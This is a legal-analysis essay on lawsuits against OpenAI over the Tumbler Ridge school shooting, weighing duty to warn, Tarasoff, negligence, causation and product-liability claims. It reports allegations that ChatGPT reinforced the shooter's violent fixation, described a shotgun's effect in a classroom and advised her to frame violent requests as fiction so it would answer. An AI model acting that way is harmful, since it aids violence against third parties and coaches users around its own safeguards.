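Florida is also investigating OpenAI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already opened a civil investigation when he announced a criminal one on 21 April 2026, after prosecutors reviewed the chat logs. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said, and both Joshi and Askins quote him in their complaints. The criminal investigation was still open when the state brought its own civil suit against OpenAI, according to Uthmeier's office.

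Uthmeier's remark leaves out the hard part of a prosecution, which is proving what a human being knew or intended. Serious crimes usually require that proof, and because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to charge the company or someone who works there. If Joshi is right that nobody at OpenAI ever saw the conversations, that would help her show that its monitoring was inadequate, but it would also make it much harder for a prosecutor to show that anyone there knowingly helped the gunman.

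## How do the Tumbler Ridge claims differ from the earlier ones?

The seven complaints of April 2026 repeat much of the legal argument in Raine. Like Adam Raine's parents, the plaintiffs call ChatGPT a defective product and accuse OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law. But they also allege, as the Raines did not, that people at OpenAI read a dangerous user's conversations and chose not to tell the police.

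### The April complaints, claim by claim

The negligence claim is mainly about the June 2025 decision. The plaintiffs must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and the alleged facts help most with breach. The plaintiffs say reviewers found the threat credible and urged OpenAI to alert the RCMP, and OpenAI admits that it did not. On its website, Edelson PC calls the threat "credible and specific". Specificity matters because a threat against a particular target is a much better reason to call the police. The only target the press has reported from those conversations is a shopping mall.

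The plaintiffs also say OpenAI again did nothing when Van Rootselaar continued the same conversations on her second account. If OpenAI is right that it discovered this account only after the shooting, nobody at the company decided to ignore it, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that a reasonable company would have found it sooner.

To win a wrongful death claim, a family must show that someone's wrongful act caused the death and that they are close enough relatives to sue. This claim depends on the others because the family has to prove that OpenAI did something wrong. Maya Gebala survived, so she and her mother are suing over her injuries instead.

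Aiding and abetting is the most serious accusation and probably the hardest to prove. The plaintiffs must show that OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar's wrongful act and gave her substantial help with it. They can cite the reviewers as evidence of knowledge and ChatGPT's answers as evidence of help, but OpenAI may not have known about the act when ChatGPT helped her. Once the reviewers had read her conversations, OpenAI closed the account rather than continuing to help her through it. Some of the worst help that Mother Jones later reported came through the second account, which OpenAI says it had not discovered. The plaintiffs need evidence that someone at OpenAI did know, or a ruling that a company can "know" whatever its software has processed.

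To win on product liability, the plaintiffs must prove that ChatGPT was defectively designed or lacked a necessary warning, and that this contributed to the attack. Maya's lawyers blame GPT-4o, which they say "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts" (quoted by Brumfiel). They also allege that ChatGPT "deepened the Shooter's violent fixation", according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026).

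In April these were largely inferences from how GPT-4o treated other people, since the chat logs were still secret. The dates were also a problem, because OpenAI made GPT-5 the standard model in ChatGPT in August 2025, although paying users could still choose GPT-4o. The plaintiffs therefore have to show which model Van Rootselaar was using in the months before the attack, or argue that GPT-4o had already done the damage by the summer.

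The Unfair Competition Law claim requires the plaintiffs to show that OpenAI's business practices cost them money or property. The Raines can point to Adam's subscription fees. The Tumbler Ridge families are not suing over anything they bought from OpenAI, so they would have to rely on losses such as medical or funeral bills. The allegation that best fits this claim, as Claims Journal reported it, is that OpenAI wanted to avoid having to contact the police each time its safety team found a user planning violence. That would be a policy, and under this law a judge can order a company to change its policies but can't award damages, so compensation for the victims would have to come from the other claims.

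### What the September complaints added

McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Sam Altman face new lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that Van Rootselaar did not shoot any of the September plaintiffs. Edelson told The Guardian that children had watched teachers and friends die and "thought they were going to get shot and killed".

He was describing two kinds of harm that California law treats differently. Someone who suffers from seeing another person hurt can normally recover only if the two are close relatives, which would exclude most classmates and teachers. But someone who was in danger herself can argue that OpenAI's negligence threatened her directly, regardless of whom she saw hurt or was related to. If California law governs these cases, the lawyers have good reason to emphasize that everyone in the building could have died.

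The distinction could be painful in Deidre Rushlow's case. Losing her students may be the worst of what she suffered, but the law may give more weight to the danger she was in. She writes in *Statement of Deidre Rushlow* that she could not have known, when she sent her students to the library, that "they were living their final moments". It was her first official year as a teacher, at the school she had attended.

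The plaintiffs also changed their account of OpenAI's motive. In April they said the company did not want to commit to calling the police in every such case. In September they said Chris Lehane's public relations and policy team had overruled the reviewers to protect OpenAI's image, which OpenAI denies. Both could be true, since a company might worry about the publicity if it began reporting users regularly.

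Negligence does not require a bad motive, but punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant, require much more than carelessness. One way to win them is to prove that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety. The lawyers called the decision "conscious" in April, and they did so again in September, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). In California, a jury can award punitive damages against a company for an employee's conduct only if a senior person took part in it, authorized it or ratified it, which may be why the lawyers allege that Altman "ratified" the decision.

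### What the amended complaints added

The plaintiffs amended their complaints in the autumn, as they gained access to the chat logs. The amended versions were under seal, but press reports and OpenAI's replies give some idea of what the plaintiffs added.

By late September, Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT vividly described to Van Rootselaar how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The magazine also reported that the chatbot advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction so that it would discuss them. If the logs contain these exchanges, the plaintiffs no longer have to infer from GPT-4o's general behavior that ChatGPT helped her.

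The date of the classroom conversation could matter a great deal. If she had it on her first account, the reviewers might have seen that she was thinking about schools. If she had it on her second, it is better evidence against the product than against the reviewers.

The plaintiffs now also seem to blame the autumn 2025 updates to ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says Van Rootselaar complained about them after a series of "safe-completion" responses. A model trained to give such responses tries to answer the harmless part of a risky request, which an older model might have refused entirely. Both sides could be partly right, because she could have received more than a refusal but less than she wanted.

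The logs may also help show whether OpenAI had a legal duty. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in a filing of 29 October that ChatGPT had acted much like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar, as McIntyre reported. He wants the court to compare OpenAI's responsibility to that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone. So the complaint, which was at first mainly about the company's silence, now depends more on what ChatGPT wrote.

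### The main cases compared

Most of what the table lists about ChatGPT and OpenAI's conduct is still alleged, but OpenAI admits that it reviewed Van Rootselaar's first account.

| Case | Who was harmed | Was that person the ChatGPT user? | What ChatGPT allegedly did | Had OpenAI staff reviewed the account? | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Adam Raine, 16, who died by suicide | Yes | Discussed suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family | The family alleges automated detection, not human review | Defective design and missing warnings |
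| Adams | Suzanne Adams, 83, whose son killed her | No, her son was | Confirmed his belief that she was a threat to him | No reported review | Wrongful death caused by a defective product |
| Florida State | Two men who died and at least five people with injuries | No, the accused gunman was | Explained how to use guns and answered questions about the campus and past shootings | No, according to one plaintiff | Negligence in designing and monitoring ChatGPT |
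| Jane Doe | A woman whose former boyfriend stalked her | No, he was | Fed his delusions and wrote pseudo-clinical reports about her | Yes, according to her complaint; OpenAI upheld a ban and then reversed it | Negligent entrustment |
| Tumbler Ridge | Eight people who died, and survivors with physical or psychological injuries | No, the shooter was | Reinforced her violent thoughts and gave her tactical advice | Yes, OpenAI admits it | Negligence in not alerting the police |

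In the first three cases, a jury would mostly judge a product. It would read what ChatGPT wrote and decide whether a better design would have produced a safer answer. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs want a jury to judge both the product and a decision that a few people made about one user after reviewing her account.

The earlier plaintiffs did criticize decisions at OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the Raines said the company could have stopped dangerous conversations or sent them to human reviewers, and already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material. They were criticizing how OpenAI built its safety system for everyone rather than a decision on Adam's account.

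Jane Doe's case is much closer to Tumbler Ridge. Edelson PC listed negligent entrustment as her first claim, ahead of those about ChatGPT's design. Doe herself wrote to warn OpenAI, whereas no future victim in Tumbler Ridge had contacted it. OpenAI also kept the first account closed in Tumbler Ridge. But the reviewers allegedly thought Van Rootselaar might shoot people, while Doe's report described harassment.

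### What blaming a decision makes easier

The alleged recommendation helps the plaintiffs show that OpenAI could foresee violence. The Raines have to argue from message scores and usage figures that the company should have recognized that Adam was in danger. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can prove what the reviewers wrote, they can show that trained employees did recognize a danger. OpenAI can reply that nobody foresaw an attack on this school, but courts usually ask whether a defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, not its place or date.

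OpenAI also can't accuse the people who died of misusing ChatGPT, as it accused Adam. It can still blame Van Rootselaar, though, and a jury could assign most of the fault to the shooter. In California, a defendant that was only negligent pays just its own percentage of the damages for losses such as pain and suffering. A defendant that commits an intentional wrong can't reduce what it owes this way, so the plaintiffs have a financial reason to pursue aiding and abetting, even though it is harder to prove than negligence.

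The claim about the police also depends less on what ChatGPT wrote. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who opposes treating chatbots as defective products, told Brumfiel that "what causes somebody to commit an atrocity is often not clear". This is a serious problem for the claim that ChatGPT pushed Van Rootselaar toward the shooting, because she might have done it anyway and a jury can't ask her. But the plaintiffs don't have to explain why she wanted to kill people to argue that the police could have stopped her. Even if ChatGPT refused her as often as OpenAI says, that would not settle whether the company's staff should have called the police.

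The plaintiffs, however, face a problem that the Raines do not, because courts have traditionally been more willing to hold a company responsible for its own dangerous product than for failing to stop someone else's violence. If Corley finds that OpenAI had no duty to act, the negligence claim over its decision not to report to the police would fail, even if that decision was terrible. The plaintiffs would then depend much more on their claims about the product.

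### Would a report have prevented the attack?

If the court recognizes a duty, the eight months between the ban and the shooting become a major obstacle. The plaintiffs have to show that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack in February 2026. For that to happen, the RCMP would have had to identify Van Rootselaar and get the report to officers who could connect it with her history. Those officers would have had to take it seriously and find a lawful way to reduce the danger, and the effect would have had to last until February.

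Suppose each of those four things had an 80 percent chance of happening, given that the ones before it had happened. The chance of all four would be about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is too low for the plaintiffs to win. At 85 percent each, it would be about 52 percent, which is just enough. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the case could depend on small differences in what a jury believes about the police.

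The calculation may be too pessimistic, because the police had several ways to help. They might have removed guns from the home, arranged psychiatric care, or persuaded Van Rootselaar's mother to lock the guns up. A visit from officers might itself have made Van Rootselaar abandon the idea, at least for a while. Any one of these might have worked even if the others had failed.

The police already knew about the fire at her home, her psychiatric history, and the guns they had taken and returned. They are not publicly known to have had evidence that she was imagining mass shootings. OpenAI had that evidence, but nothing on the public record shows that it knew the rest. This is the best argument that a report would have mattered, because an officer with all of this information would have seen that a 17-year-old with a psychiatric history was describing gun violence and living in a home where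 police had previously found guns.

OpenAI can reply that the police had already received warnings about her, and that a report about disturbing chatbot conversations might have led only to another visit and another note in the file.

Officers also might not have found the two guns she used, which the authorities say were not the ones police had returned. Canada abolished its registry of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, so officers would have had to ask or search to find out what guns were in the house. If either gun arrived after the summer of 2025, a search in June would have missed it.

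Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to take guns from someone who cannot safely have them, and can act without one in an emergency. If a court bans a person from having guns, it can also restrict access to guns that belong to others in the household. Officers would have needed convincing evidence for any of this, and it is unclear whether conversations about a distant shopping mall would have been enough. They would have had even less reason to warn the school in Tumbler Ridge.

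A report about the second account could have come much closer to the shooting. If Van Rootselaar continued to discuss mass violence there, the police might have received a more urgent warning, with less time for its effect to wear off. But OpenAI says it had not found that account, so the plaintiffs' best evidence of what the company knew dates from June 2025, several months before what may have been the best chance to prevent the shooting. OpenAI also says her use of ChatGPT fell sharply, which could weaken the later part of the case because the company would have had fewer chances to notice her. Even so, one explicit conversation shortly before the attack could matter more than hundreds of earlier ones.

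British Columbia is suing OpenAI, but it also pays the RCMP to police towns such as Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI is likely to ask why the warnings the police already had were not enough. The province will have to defend how the police handled those warnings while arguing that one more warning would have changed the outcome.

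## Did OpenAI have a legal duty to warn the police?

The negligence claim against OpenAI for not warning the police in June 2025 depends first on whether the company had a duty of care. Corley, not a jury, will decide that question. Both sides have so far argued it under California law.

### Why there is usually no duty to rescue

Everyone in California must take reasonable care not to injure other people, but they generally don't have to protect a stranger from somebody else. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the leading recent decision on the subject, the Supreme Court of California said that a person who comes across someone drowning or being mugged generally has no legal duty to step in.

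The judges accepted that this rule can produce morally questionable results. They gave several reasons why it has lasted, mainly that people should be free to decide whether to help a stranger without fearing a lawsuit. They also said it would be hard to write a workable rule for cases where fifty people might all have failed to rescue the same victim. That problem hardly arises here, because OpenAI held Van Rootselaar's conversations and employed people to read them.

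To win on the failure to warn, the plaintiffs need an exception to the rule. The best known is a special relationship, such as the one between therapist and patient. A defendant can also be liable if it starts to help and does so carelessly, or if its own conduct made the danger worse. Legislatures can create a duty by statute as well.

### The Tarasoff case

The plaintiffs' main precedent is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaints in that case, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff.

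The psychologist, Lawrence Moore, decided with two colleagues that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital for observation, and asked the campus police to help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, and told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes and not to have Poddar confined. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

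A trial court dismissed her parents' suit, but the Supreme Court revived part of it. It held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. The court allowed the parents to try to prove that the therapists had been negligent, but did not itself find that they had been.

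Tarasoff resembles Tumbler Ridge in that staff allegedly recognized a dangerous person and someone senior allegedly stopped them from going further. But the therapists in Tarasoff had told the police, whereas OpenAI told nobody outside the company. The therapists' alleged failure was not warning the victim or her family.

The part of the decision about the campus police is much better for OpenAI. The court ruled that the officers had no duty to warn Tarasoff, even though they had heard about the threat and had held Poddar in custody, because they had no special relationship with either of them. If OpenAI persuades Corley that it was more like the officers than the therapists, the reviewers' alleged recommendation won't create a duty by itself.

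Psychiatric associations had told the court that therapists' predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. The court replied that therapists need only show ordinary professional skill, and that a bad outcome does not prove they judged carelessly. OpenAI can use that reasoning to defend its June 2025 decision even if a court finds that it had a duty to warn. That defense is weaker if its reviewers did predict violence, because the court stressed that the therapists in *Tarasoff* had allegedly done so too. Justice Stanley Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually foreseen violence, because he doubted that anyone could say what they *should* have foreseen. The allegations about OpenAI's reviewers would fit even that narrower rule.

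The court also weighed patients' privacy. It accepted that many patients express violent thoughts and few act on them, so therapists should not routinely report such talk. But it concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins".

### How California narrowed the duty

Therapists disliked the decision, and California's legislature responded in 1985 with section 43.92 of the Civil Code. Justia's *CACI No. 503A. Psychotherapist’s Duty to Protect Intended Victim From Patient’s Threat*, a copy of the state's standard jury instruction with notes, explains that the legislature wanted to limit therapists' liability. Legal writers nevertheless sometimes describe the section as codifying *Tarasoff*. The section, as reproduced in Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022), bars suits against psychotherapists over a patient's violence unless the patient has told them of "a serious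 threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim or victims".

The statute therefore removed the riskiest part of *Tarasoff* for therapists, liability for failing to predict violence that a patient had never threatened. Therapists can meet the remaining duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. In *SB 1134* (2012), the California Legislature changed the duty to "warn and protect" to a duty to "protect", but instructed courts to interpret the section as before.

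States disagree on whether therapists must break a confidence to warn or protect a potential victim. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), 29 states require it, 17 allow but do not require it, and four have not recognized any such duty. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, favors extending a limited version of the duty to AI companies.

### The two-step test

*Brown* settled a disagreement among California's lower courts about how to decide when anyone, therapist or not, has a legal duty to protect people from a third person. Three young taekwondo athletes had sued USA Taekwondo (the sport's national governing body) and the US Olympic Committee, saying the organizations should have protected them from sexual abuse by their coach.

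The court set out a two-step test. A judge first asks whether a special relationship or some other recognized basis creates a duty to protect. If not, the inquiry ends. If so, the judge asks whether policy reasons should limit or remove the duty, using the Rowland factors, named after a 1968 case. These include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, how blameworthy that conduct was, whether a duty would prevent future harm, what burden it would put on the defendant and the community, and whether insurance is available.

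Some lower courts had used the Rowland factors to create a duty where no special relationship existed. *Brown* ended that practice, which matters for OpenAI. The plaintiffs have a sympathetic argument that the shooting was foreseeable and that one phone call would have taken little effort. But a court would consider that argument only at the second step, and the failure-to-warn claim must pass the first step to get there.

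A defendant can have a special relationship with either the victim or the dangerous person. The first kind gives the victim a right to expect protection from the defendant, as a hotel guest can from an innkeeper. The people of Tumbler Ridge had no such relationship with OpenAI, so the plaintiffs need to show one between OpenAI and the shooter. The Supreme Court of California said that this kind "entails an ability to control" the dangerous person's conduct.

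In the taekwondo case, a lower court had found such a relationship between USA Taekwondo and the coach, because the organization had registered, disciplined and finally banned him. It found none between the Olympic Committee and the coach, because the committee could regulate USA Taekwondo but did not control him. The Supreme Court approved the test without saying whether the lower court had applied it correctly.

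OpenAI could also ban users, and it banned Van Rootselaar. But a coach abuses athletes through a position that his sport's governing body gives him, so banning him from coaching removes much of the danger. Closing a ChatGPT account does not affect the user's access to guns. If the plaintiffs rely on OpenAI's control over the account, they will have to explain how that amounted to control over what she did offline.

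They can answer that a therapist's control is often modest too. Poddar was a voluntary outpatient who could stop coming at any time. Moore could try to have him confined but couldn't do it alone, and his attempt failed. If that was enough control in *Tarasoff*, control can't mean physical power over someone's movements.

### Was ChatGPT like a therapist?

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, made the comparison with a therapist in his October filing. OpenAI replied in its motion of 18 November that "neither defendants nor ChatGPT are 'licensed psychotherapist[s]' under California law", according to McIntyre.

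The reply is correct as a description, and there is a sensible reason for the difference to matter in law. A psychotherapist has training in recognizing danger, agrees to treat a particular person, and works under professional rules about confidentiality. ChatGPT helps with homework and recipes, and talks about feelings when a user brings them up. A legal duty based only on listening to someone's troubles would also apply to many friends and hairdressers.

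Showing that ChatGPT is not a therapist rules out only one of the relationships that can create a duty, and courts have been willing to add others. The judges in *Tarasoff* based the duty on the therapist's relationship with the patient, not on a license. They drew on cases in which hospitals had failed to control dangerous patients and doctors had failed to warn families about contagious diseases. In *Brown*, the court's examples of special relationships included parents and children, colleges and students, and employers and employees.

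The argument could also backfire. Section 43.92 protects psychotherapists, so if OpenAI is not one, it cannot use the section's limits either. In theory, it could then be held to the older and broader rule of *Tarasoff*, which includes liability for dangers it should have noticed. But a judge is unlikely to put a heavier duty on a software company than on a trained clinician, and a judge who applied the clinician's duty to OpenAI would probably apply the limits too.

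The plaintiffs face a further difficulty because they say ChatGPT played the role of therapist, but the people who allegedly recognized the danger were reviewers who had never communicated with Van Rootselaar. In *Tarasoff*, Moore both treated Poddar and heard the threat. But the court also allowed the claim to go ahead against Powelson, who had countermanded Moore, and against the university as the employer, so it did not limit responsibility to the treating therapist.

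Her chat logs may matter more than either side's analogy. Comparing ChatGPT to a therapist will look reasonable if the logs show months of conversations in which it invited her to confide, offered something like treatment and discouraged her from seeing anyone else, but not if they mostly show her extracting information about weapons. The plaintiffs described her use of the second account as "pseudo-therapy" as early as March, before they had the logs. Even if that description is accurate, it wouldn't show what the reviewers knew, because they saw only the first account.

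### The missing victim

Nobody has reported that Van Rootselaar named a future victim in the conversations OpenAI reviewed. The only target the press has identified from them is a famous shopping mall, but she attacked her own family and a school. This is a serious weakness in the plaintiffs' case under California's standard for therapists, which requires a "reasonably identifiable" victim. Shoppers at a mall are hard to describe that way, and the people who died in Tumbler Ridge were not among them.

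The Supreme Court of California had already considered a threat against an unnamed victim in 1980, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. The county had released a violent juvenile who had said he would kill a young child in his neighborhood, and he killed a five-year-old within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had threatened no particular child. The case is close enough to the Tumbler Ridge claim to be a problem for the plaintiffs. They can argue that *Thompson* concerned a public body deciding whom to release, and that the court worried about the burden of issuing warnings after every release.

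They also have a practical argument. The victim's identity matters when the only useful step is to telephone her. It matters much less when the useful step is to tell the police who the dangerous person is, since officers can visit the user without knowing whom she might attack. The complaints allege a threat "against real people", a phrase that may be meant to distinguish the user's conversations from fiction without specifying which people.

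Lior notes that courts since *Tarasoff* have disagreed about how specific a threat must be. She expects this question to come up often with chatbots, because users talk about violence in general terms far more often than they name a target. Jane Doe has a much stronger position on this point than the Tumbler Ridge families, because she wrote to OpenAI herself to say who was stalking her.

### Had OpenAI taken on the job of reviewing threats?

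The plaintiffs could also make an argument that does not depend on therapy. Under the rule on negligent undertakings, a person who chooses to help without having a duty to do so may have to use reasonable care. For example, a passer-by can ignore a swimmer in trouble, but may be liable if they set out in a boat to help and carelessly run into the swimmer.

OpenAI chose to build software to detect threats, employ investigators to read what the software flagged, and write a policy on when to tell the police. One of the September complaints calls the reviewers "trained threat-assessment professionals", according to Bond. Jason Kwon, defending them, said his teams "work hard to define standards and processes" for reporting cases to law enforcement. Emphasizing how carefully OpenAI does this work makes it easier to argue that the company had taken it on.

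But volunteers are not legally responsible for everything that follows. In a 1983 case discussed in *Brown*, highway patrol officers helped an injured driver after an accident. The driver argued that they should also have preserved evidence for her lawsuit, but the court held that helping at the roadside did not commit them to that. OpenAI can similarly argue that it reviewed accounts to enforce its own rules, and that it enforced them by closing this one.

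California courts also usually require that the careless help left someone worse off, that someone relied on it, or that the volunteer was carrying out a duty someone else owed. The argument for reliance looks very weak here. People in Tumbler Ridge did not know that OpenAI was reading Van Rootselaar's conversations, so they can't have relied on that monitoring. No one has publicly alleged that the RCMP relied on it either.

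It is also hard to say that the review increased the danger. If OpenAI had never reviewed Van Rootselaar's account, she would have kept it and the police would still have known nothing. The plaintiffs might argue that the ban pushed her onto a new account that nobody was watching, but they would need evidence that OpenAI would have watched the old one more closely. I think this theory is weaker than it first appears, and it would have been much stronger if OpenAI had publicly promised before June 2025 to report credible threats.

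### If ChatGPT made the danger worse

Part of the plaintiffs' negligence case may not require a special relationship. In a footnote to *Brown*, the Supreme Court of California wrote that the no-duty rule does not protect a defendant whose own conduct increased the risk. In another footnote, the court told judges not to dwell on whether the defendant acted or failed to act, but to ask "whether the actor's entire conduct created a risk of harm".

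That could change how Corley sees the case. OpenAI resembles the bystander at the mugging if it merely overheard a dangerous person, but it looks more like someone who helped the mugger if ChatGPT encouraged her and gave her tactical advice. The reports that the chatbot described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom are therefore relevant to duty as well as to whether the product was defective.

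A duty based on what ChatGPT wrote is most naturally a duty to take care over what it writes. To turn it into a duty to call the police, the plaintiffs would have to argue that OpenAI had added to a danger and so had to reduce it once its employees found out. That argument is reasonable if the harmful exchanges came before the review. If they came afterwards, on an account OpenAI says it had not discovered, the company did not know there was anything to report.

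OpenAI has an easier no-duty argument in the Florida State University litigation, because no employee is known to have read the accused man's conversations.

### What would a duty to report cost?

If the plaintiffs get past the first step, Corley will have to consider how much the duty would burden OpenAI and everyone else. She would be setting a rule for a type of case, so reporting one 17-year-old in British Columbia is only a small part of that burden. The larger part would be false reports, and even very accurate software would produce a lot of them.

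Suppose a company checks 100 million users, 100 of whom would go on to commit a serious attack. Its software flags 90 of those 100 and one in every thousand of the others. Reviewers then read everything the software flagged. They report 80 of the 90 future attackers and one in every hundred of the flagged users who are harmless. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Stage (assumed figures) | Future attackers | Harmless users | Share who are future attackers |
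|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Users the software flags | 90 | about 100,000 | about 0.09% |
| Users the reviewers report | 80 | about 1,000 | about 7% |

The software in this example wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of harmless users, yet more than 99.9 percent of its flags are false. Harmless users outnumber attackers by a million to one, so even that small error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. A company that forwarded every flag would send the police about 1,100 names for each real attacker.

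Human review helps so much because the reviewers start from a smaller and more dangerous group. In this example, their error rate is ten times the software's, but the people they review are about 900 times as likely to attack as an ordinary user. There are still around 12 false reports for every real attacker. Police might find that tolerable, especially if some of those 12 people needed help.

The work would be considerable but feasible. At ten minutes for each flagged user, it would take about 17,000 hours, or eight or nine people working full time for a year. The example also overstates the reviewers' accuracy a little, because whatever fooled the software, such as a realistic crime story, may fool a person too.

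Under a stricter threshold, reviewers would report only people who seemed about to attack. They might then report 40 of the 100 attackers, along with 100 harmless users. The police would get much better reports, but none about the other 60 attackers. OpenAI chose a threshold of this kind when it required planning to be both credible and imminent, and Van Rootselaar did not meet it.

In 1976 the Supreme Court of California called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for lives saved. The court was considering therapists, who have a limited number of patients. Lior points out that AI companies hold private information about millions of people, including what they say about their health and relationships, so the companies would make far more mistakes. She also doubts that moderators can predict violence when trained clinicians struggle to.

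But the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs do not need a rule requiring OpenAI to report everything its software flags. They could win with a duty that begins only when the company's own reviewers have read the conversations and concluded that a user is a credible threat. This duty would not require any additional monitoring. The burden on OpenAI would depend on how often its reviewers reach that conclusion and the company does nothing, which discovery could reveal.

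### Would companies stop looking?

If the duty depends on what reviewers actually know, a company could avoid it by not reviewing accounts, or by telling reviewers not to write down their recommendations. Lior recognizes this danger, but she thinks courts would not let a company escape the duty by deliberately ignoring clear evidence of harm.

Extending the duty to threats that a company *should* have noticed would close the gap, but it would push companies to search everyone's conversations. Lior warns that governments could collect and misuse what the companies find. Such a duty might also raise a problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, because a court could treat a company as an agent of the state if the law forces it to search. Mosk had a different worry about therapists in 1976, but it also casts doubt on a "should have known" rule for chatbots.

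The Gavalas case shows why it is hard to say when a company has a duty to warn. According to the complaint, as Lior summarizes it, Google's systems flagged Jonathan Gavalas's account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks, and Google never restricted it. She thinks that may be enough to support a duty. That many flags would be a good reason for a person to review the account. It is less clear that they would justify calling the police, because 38 flags from the same software are not 38 independent pieces of evidence, and much depends on what the content was.

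Lior also argues that a duty to report would be easier to justify for technology companies than for therapists, because therapists owe their patients strict confidentiality and the companies usually promise much less. Many privacy advocates would find this perverse. The trouble is that people may tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else, however little privacy the company promises. If they expected to be reported to the police, some would stop talking, and ChatGPT might have persuaded a few of them to get help.

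A narrow duty tied to human review would partly address both former FBI agent Michael German's objection to false alarms and threat assessment specialists' worry that organizations talk themselves out of reporting. It would still depend on police handling the reports sensibly.

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, objects to leaving the decision with the company. He told Bond that the shooting shows the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves when the law could require them to report violent threats. Marple now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that identifies risks from AI, so he has a professional interest in the subject.

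Kwon answered criticism of the reviewers by saying how much they care, and that they come to work knowing they may face a decision "they'll think about for the rest of their lives". That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Marple, because conscientious reviewers can still work for a company that has its own reasons not to call the police. A legal duty would let them cite the law when a manager disagreed.

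### How OpenAI changed its rules

OpenAI's published wording about warning the police has become firmer. In August 2025 the company wrote that it "may" refer an imminent threat to the police. By April 2026, when the first California suits were filed, it said it notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to Bond.

The wording also changed. Ann O'Leary had referred to *planning* when she explained the June 2025 decision, whereas the April statement refers to a *risk* of harm, which fits her description of the new protocol. But the statement still includes the word "imminent". If OpenAI would now report the 2025 account, as O'Leary says, it must be reading that word more loosely than it did, because the attack was eight months away.

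The effect of this change depends on how often OpenAI actually calls the police, which can't be determined from the wording. A company could announce a lower threshold but apply it sparingly, or it could already have been reporting more cases before the announcement.

The new rules may be of limited use to the plaintiffs. Federal courts do not let a plaintiff use safety improvements made after a harm to prove that the defendant was negligent, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. But O'Leary's letter suggests that some of the changes came before the shooting, so the plaintiffs may be able to use those.

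The April promise could matter more to future victims. A company that tells the public "we notify law enforcement" goes much further toward taking on that job than one that says it may notify them, and people could reasonably start to rely on the promise.

### What a reporting law might require

A legislature could settle the question more clearly than Corley can. She has to decide whether a duty existed in June 2025, using precedents about therapists, coaches and innkeepers. Lawmakers could define which threats companies must report, to whom and how quickly, and could protect companies that make honest mistakes.

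One US law already works roughly this way. It requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse when they find it, but not to search for it, which helps avoid the Fourth Amendment problem. A law on violent threats could copy that structure, but it would be harder to apply, because a conversation about guns may come from someone planning an attack, a novelist or a frightened teenager, while an illegal image is usually recognizable.

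Existing privacy laws mostly permit companies to warn the police. The Stored Communications Act lets a service disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Canada's federal privacy law has a comparable exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security. Companies that use the word "imminent" in their reporting rules may have these exceptions in mind. The exceptions protect a company that calls the police in an emergency, but they don't penalize one that decides not to.

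A 2025 California law on companion chatbots, aimed mainly at self-harm, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. It would not have required anyone to tell the RCMP about a threat to other people. In Canada, Niki Sharma asked for changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable for what their products do. Criminal liability might lead companies to report more, but without a clear threshold they could end up sending the police nearly everything.

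## Can OpenAI be held liable for what ChatGPT said?

If Judge Corley finds that OpenAI had no duty to warn the police, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' case will depend largely on what ChatGPT wrote to the shooter. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI aided and abetted the killings. Some of OpenAI's possible defenses are much stronger against these two claims than against the claim that it should have called the RCMP.

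### Is ChatGPT a product?

Product liability law developed around physical goods such as cars and ladders. Plaintiffs like it because they don't have to prove carelessness. The Supreme Court of California extended it to bystanders in 1969, in a case about a car crash, so it does not matter that the people killed at Tumbler Ridge weren't using ChatGPT.

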